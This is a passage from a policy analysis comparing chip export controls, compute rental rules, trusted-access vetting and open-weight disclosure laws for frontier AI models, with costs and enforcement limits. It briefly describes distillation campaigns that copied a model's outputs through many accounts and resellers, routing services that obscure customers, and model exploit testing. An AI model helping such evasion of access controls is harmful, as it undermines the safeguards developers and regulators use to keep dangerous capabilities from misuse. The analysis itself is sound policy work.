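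The developer's legal duties concern the model, regardless of who uses it. California requires a model report by the release date if training took more than 10^26 operations. A large developer that fails to publish one could face a penalty of up to $1 million.

The subsidiary still needs chips to run the model, but 500 rented H100s would be plenty. Each has 80 gigabytes of memory, and a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes if each parameter needs one byte:

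(500 × 80) ÷ 1,000 = 40 copies

The real number would be lower because the chips also need memory for users' conversations. Even so, the subsidiary could serve many users with a large American model on American chips without anyone needing a licence.

A customer that uses an open-weight model instead might not get the capability that led to the API model being restricted. In July 2026, British and American government testers gave models 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in V8, a component of web browsers. China's Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model on this test, never managed to run arbitrary code, the most serious kind of break-in. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the best closed models did so on 20 tasks on average, with their safeguards off. As long as that gap lasts, trusted access still keeps some capability from unvetted users.

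### The four regimes side by side

Each request falls mainly under a different regime.

| | Buying chips | Renting computing power | Using a restricted model | Downloading open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regime | Chip export rules | November data-centre rule | Developers' trusted-access schemes | Disclosure laws in California and the EU |
| Object controlled | The chip | The chip, based on who uses it remotely | A capability | Nothing; the laws require documents about the model |
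| Trigger | Chip performance, destination and parent's headquarters | Over 12 million TPP for customers based in China and similar countries | Customer asks for a capability the public doesn't get | Training compute above 10^26 operations in California, 10^25 in the EU |
| Party responsible | Exporter or reseller | Exporter or data-centre operator | Developer, by its own choice | Developer |
| Evidence required | Ownership, end use, delivery site | Ownership, resellers' customers, total power supplied | Identity, ownership, credentials, description of the work | Safety framework and model report |
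| Regulator | BIS | BIS | None | California's emergency office and attorney general; EU AI Office |
| Timing | Before export | Before export or a change of use | Before access, then continuous monitoring | By release, with later updates |
| Sanction | Up to twice the transaction's value; prison if wilful | Same, plus possible export bans | Customer loses access | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to 3% of turnover or €15 million in the EU |

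### Nationality, risk and purpose

If the subsidiary's parent had its headquarters in Seoul instead of Shenzhen, renting 1,000 chips would no longer need a licence, and Anthropic's ownership rule would not apply. Buying chips would still need a licence, because BIS sees Singapore as a diversion risk, but BIS would probably be more willing to grant it. The change would not affect the download.

Suppose the open-weight model turned out to be much better at designing viruses. A large developer would have to disclose that risk in California and explain what it had done about it, but the rules on chips would not change. The disclosure laws would not stop the subsidiary from downloading the model, although the developer might decide to keep the weights private because of the findings.

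Finally, suppose the subsidiary wanted to use the restricted model to break into a competitor's network instead of testing its own. Of the four regimes, only trusted access is designed to detect that difference. Export rules depend on purpose in some cases, such as military use and the exemption for recommender systems. But a chatbot company in Shenzhen needs the same licence for advanced chips whether or not its intentions are harmful.

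### What developers could borrow from chip sellers

Ownership checks carry over best between chip sales and model access, since the same subsidiary can ask for both. The Atlantic Council recommends extending these checks through the whole chain of AI resellers and business customers. It draws on its study of spyware companies, which set up subsidiaries in other countries to get around export controls. It also suggests tracking executives and owners, because people from a restricted company often reappear at a new one.

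These checks have limits even for chips. Avellar and Grunewald write that exporters mostly collect documents to confirm that a buyer is not a front company. They propose software that searches corporate records for hidden links, but rate it only moderately effective because sophisticated buyers can hide behind complex company structures.

Warning signs may work better for models than for chips, because a developer can watch how a customer behaves for months, while a chip seller sees an order and perhaps a delivery address. CNAS describes a distillation campaign in which MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. An ordinary business would rarely switch that fast across many accounts.

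Developers could also adopt the exporters' principle that a company may not deliberately avoid learning the facts. A developer that noticed hundreds of accounts sharing a payment card would then have to ask why.

Record-keeping rules are harder to copy. Keeping ownership documents for five years seems reasonable, but keeping every prompt that long would create a huge store of private conversations. Developers could keep the evidence behind an approval for years and delete ordinary conversations much sooner.

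Voluntary disclosure would need a regulator that could reward it, as BIS does with lower penalties. A developer that discovers it has approved a front company has no designated regulator to tell, and after the government's response to Anthropic's disclosures in October, it might prefer to say nothing. A vetting law could promise lower penalties for prompt reports, though a developer that ignored obvious warning signs shouldn't get the full reduction.

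### Where the comparison with chips breaks down

An inspector can count chips and compare their serial numbers with export records, though this is not foolproof. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment in which prosecutors allege that three men connected to the server maker Super Micro helped smuggle servers to China and staged non-working replicas with serial-number stickers for inspectors. But an inspector can switch on a suspicious server to see whether it works, and the government could order the owner to send a randomly chosen chip to a US embassy within 48 hours. A model's answers have no serial numbers, and nobody can recall them to check where they went.

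The number of customers differs even more. Avellar and Grunewald name only a few major chip distributors, though many smaller resellers operate below them. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. A licensing office might be able to spend a week on each chip buyer, but it could not review every model user. Even at one minute each, reviewing 200 million people would take about 3.3 million hours, or a year's work for roughly 1,700 officials.

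Access is also much easier to resell than servers, which a smuggler has to move across a border. A reseller can pass on a model's answers within seconds. CNAS describes a supply chain that includes routing services, which offer many companies' models through a single API. Many of their users are legitimate developers who want the cheapest suitable model, but the account an AI company vetted may belong to a routing service with thousands of customers the company doesn't know.

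A developer can cut off a customer's access to a model at once, as a cloud company can with rented computing power. Mistaken approvals are therefore less serious than with chips, and approval can be quicker if monitoring continues. But the customer keeps whatever it has already copied, even after its account is closed. CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic attributed to three Chinese companies amounted to 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is 23 to 62 times the estimated 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek's R1 model used in supervised fine-tuning, one stage of its training.

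### Licences, bank-style checks or neither

Supporters of government rules argue that developers can't solve the problem separately. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, from a think tank that favours targeted government action, calls the industry's defences necessary but insufficient. One reason, according to CNAS, is that a customer can spread its requests across OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon so that each sees only a fragment. Legal and privacy limits also discourage companies from sharing live information about suspicious users.

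Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues for several layers of control, including controls on access to running models, because buyers will get around any single one. The Singapore example supports this. A company that can't buy chips may still be able to rent them, and one that can't rent enough may still be able to use an American model through an API.

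Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, replies that policymakers should first ask how much distillation adds to the threat. CNAS concedes that nobody has measured this properly. Doing so would require training the same model with and without the copied data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS still thinks the evidence justifies action, partly because successful companies would be unlikely to put so much effort into campaigns that didn't help them. Their effort is reasonable evidence that distillation is useful, but it doesn't show much about how far restrictions would set China back.

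Other critics worry about the government's judgement. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that all software has flaws that need patching and a flaw is not automatically a national security crisis. This is a strong objection to shutting a model down over one bypass, but a weaker one to checking who owns a customer that buys millions of answers.

The economic objection is that foreign customers will go elsewhere. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model the day after the June order, advertising access without borders, and that Chinese open-weight models had reached about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a large routing service. Neither fact shows that the order drove customers away. Z.ai must have trained its model before the order, and the growth on OpenRouter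 began in late 2024. OpenRouter's users may also care more about price than the average business does.

This objection has better support in history. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because the United States might switch GPS off in a crisis, even though it was an ally and GPS was free. They describe the June order as a shift from controlling things to controlling relationships. Because one letter can suspend such a relationship, an ally may reasonably doubt it.

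Supporters can answer that a bank-style check does not have to cut off allies, because developers would still decide whom to serve. The law could cover only customers who want restricted capabilities or buy access in bulk. It could also give developers legal protection to share warning signs, as American banks already do to detect fraud. Avellar and Grunewald suggest such an arrangement for cloud companies, whose customers can split work among several providers.

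Egan and Heim reached a similar conclusion about rented chips in 2023. They opposed a complete ban on Chinese access to American cloud services, arguing that US companies would lose market share and China would build its own capacity in response. They preferred monitoring, with limits on the riskiest customers. Bank-style customer checks for bulk and restricted access seem the better starting point for models too, because requiring a licence for every foreign user would disrupt far more people.

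### What the checks cost

Comparable figures on compliance costs are scarce, and the available ones measure different things. Semafor reported lost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars from Anthropic's ownership rule, but that figure excludes the cost of checking customers. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate that a system for checking chips' locations by timing signals to nearby servers would cost less than $1 million to develop and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run.

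The relative cost of vetting depends heavily on the size of each sale. With invented prices, a $5,000 ownership investigation adds 0.02% to the cost of a $25 million chip order. A $2 identity check adds 10% to the first month of a $20 subscription, and checking 200 million users would cost $400 million. This is another reason to limit thorough checks to large customers and restricted capabilities.

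Some costs fall on other countries. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, reported that Singapore was assessing the November rule, which could end South-East Asia's data-centre boom. This warning came before the rule took effect, and the actual cost will depend on how many licences BIS grants and how much the region's data centres rely on Chinese customers.

The administration asked Congress for $450 million for BIS for the 2027 financial year, but Avellar and Grunewald think even that would not fully close the agency's resource gap. They propose relying heavily on private auditors, which would shift much of the expense to exporters and their customers.

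Under voluntary checks, a strict developer also loses business to a more permissive one. When Anthropic turns away a Chinese-owned company in Singapore, OpenAI or Google may accept it. A common rule would remove that disadvantage among American developers, though the customer could still choose a Chinese model.
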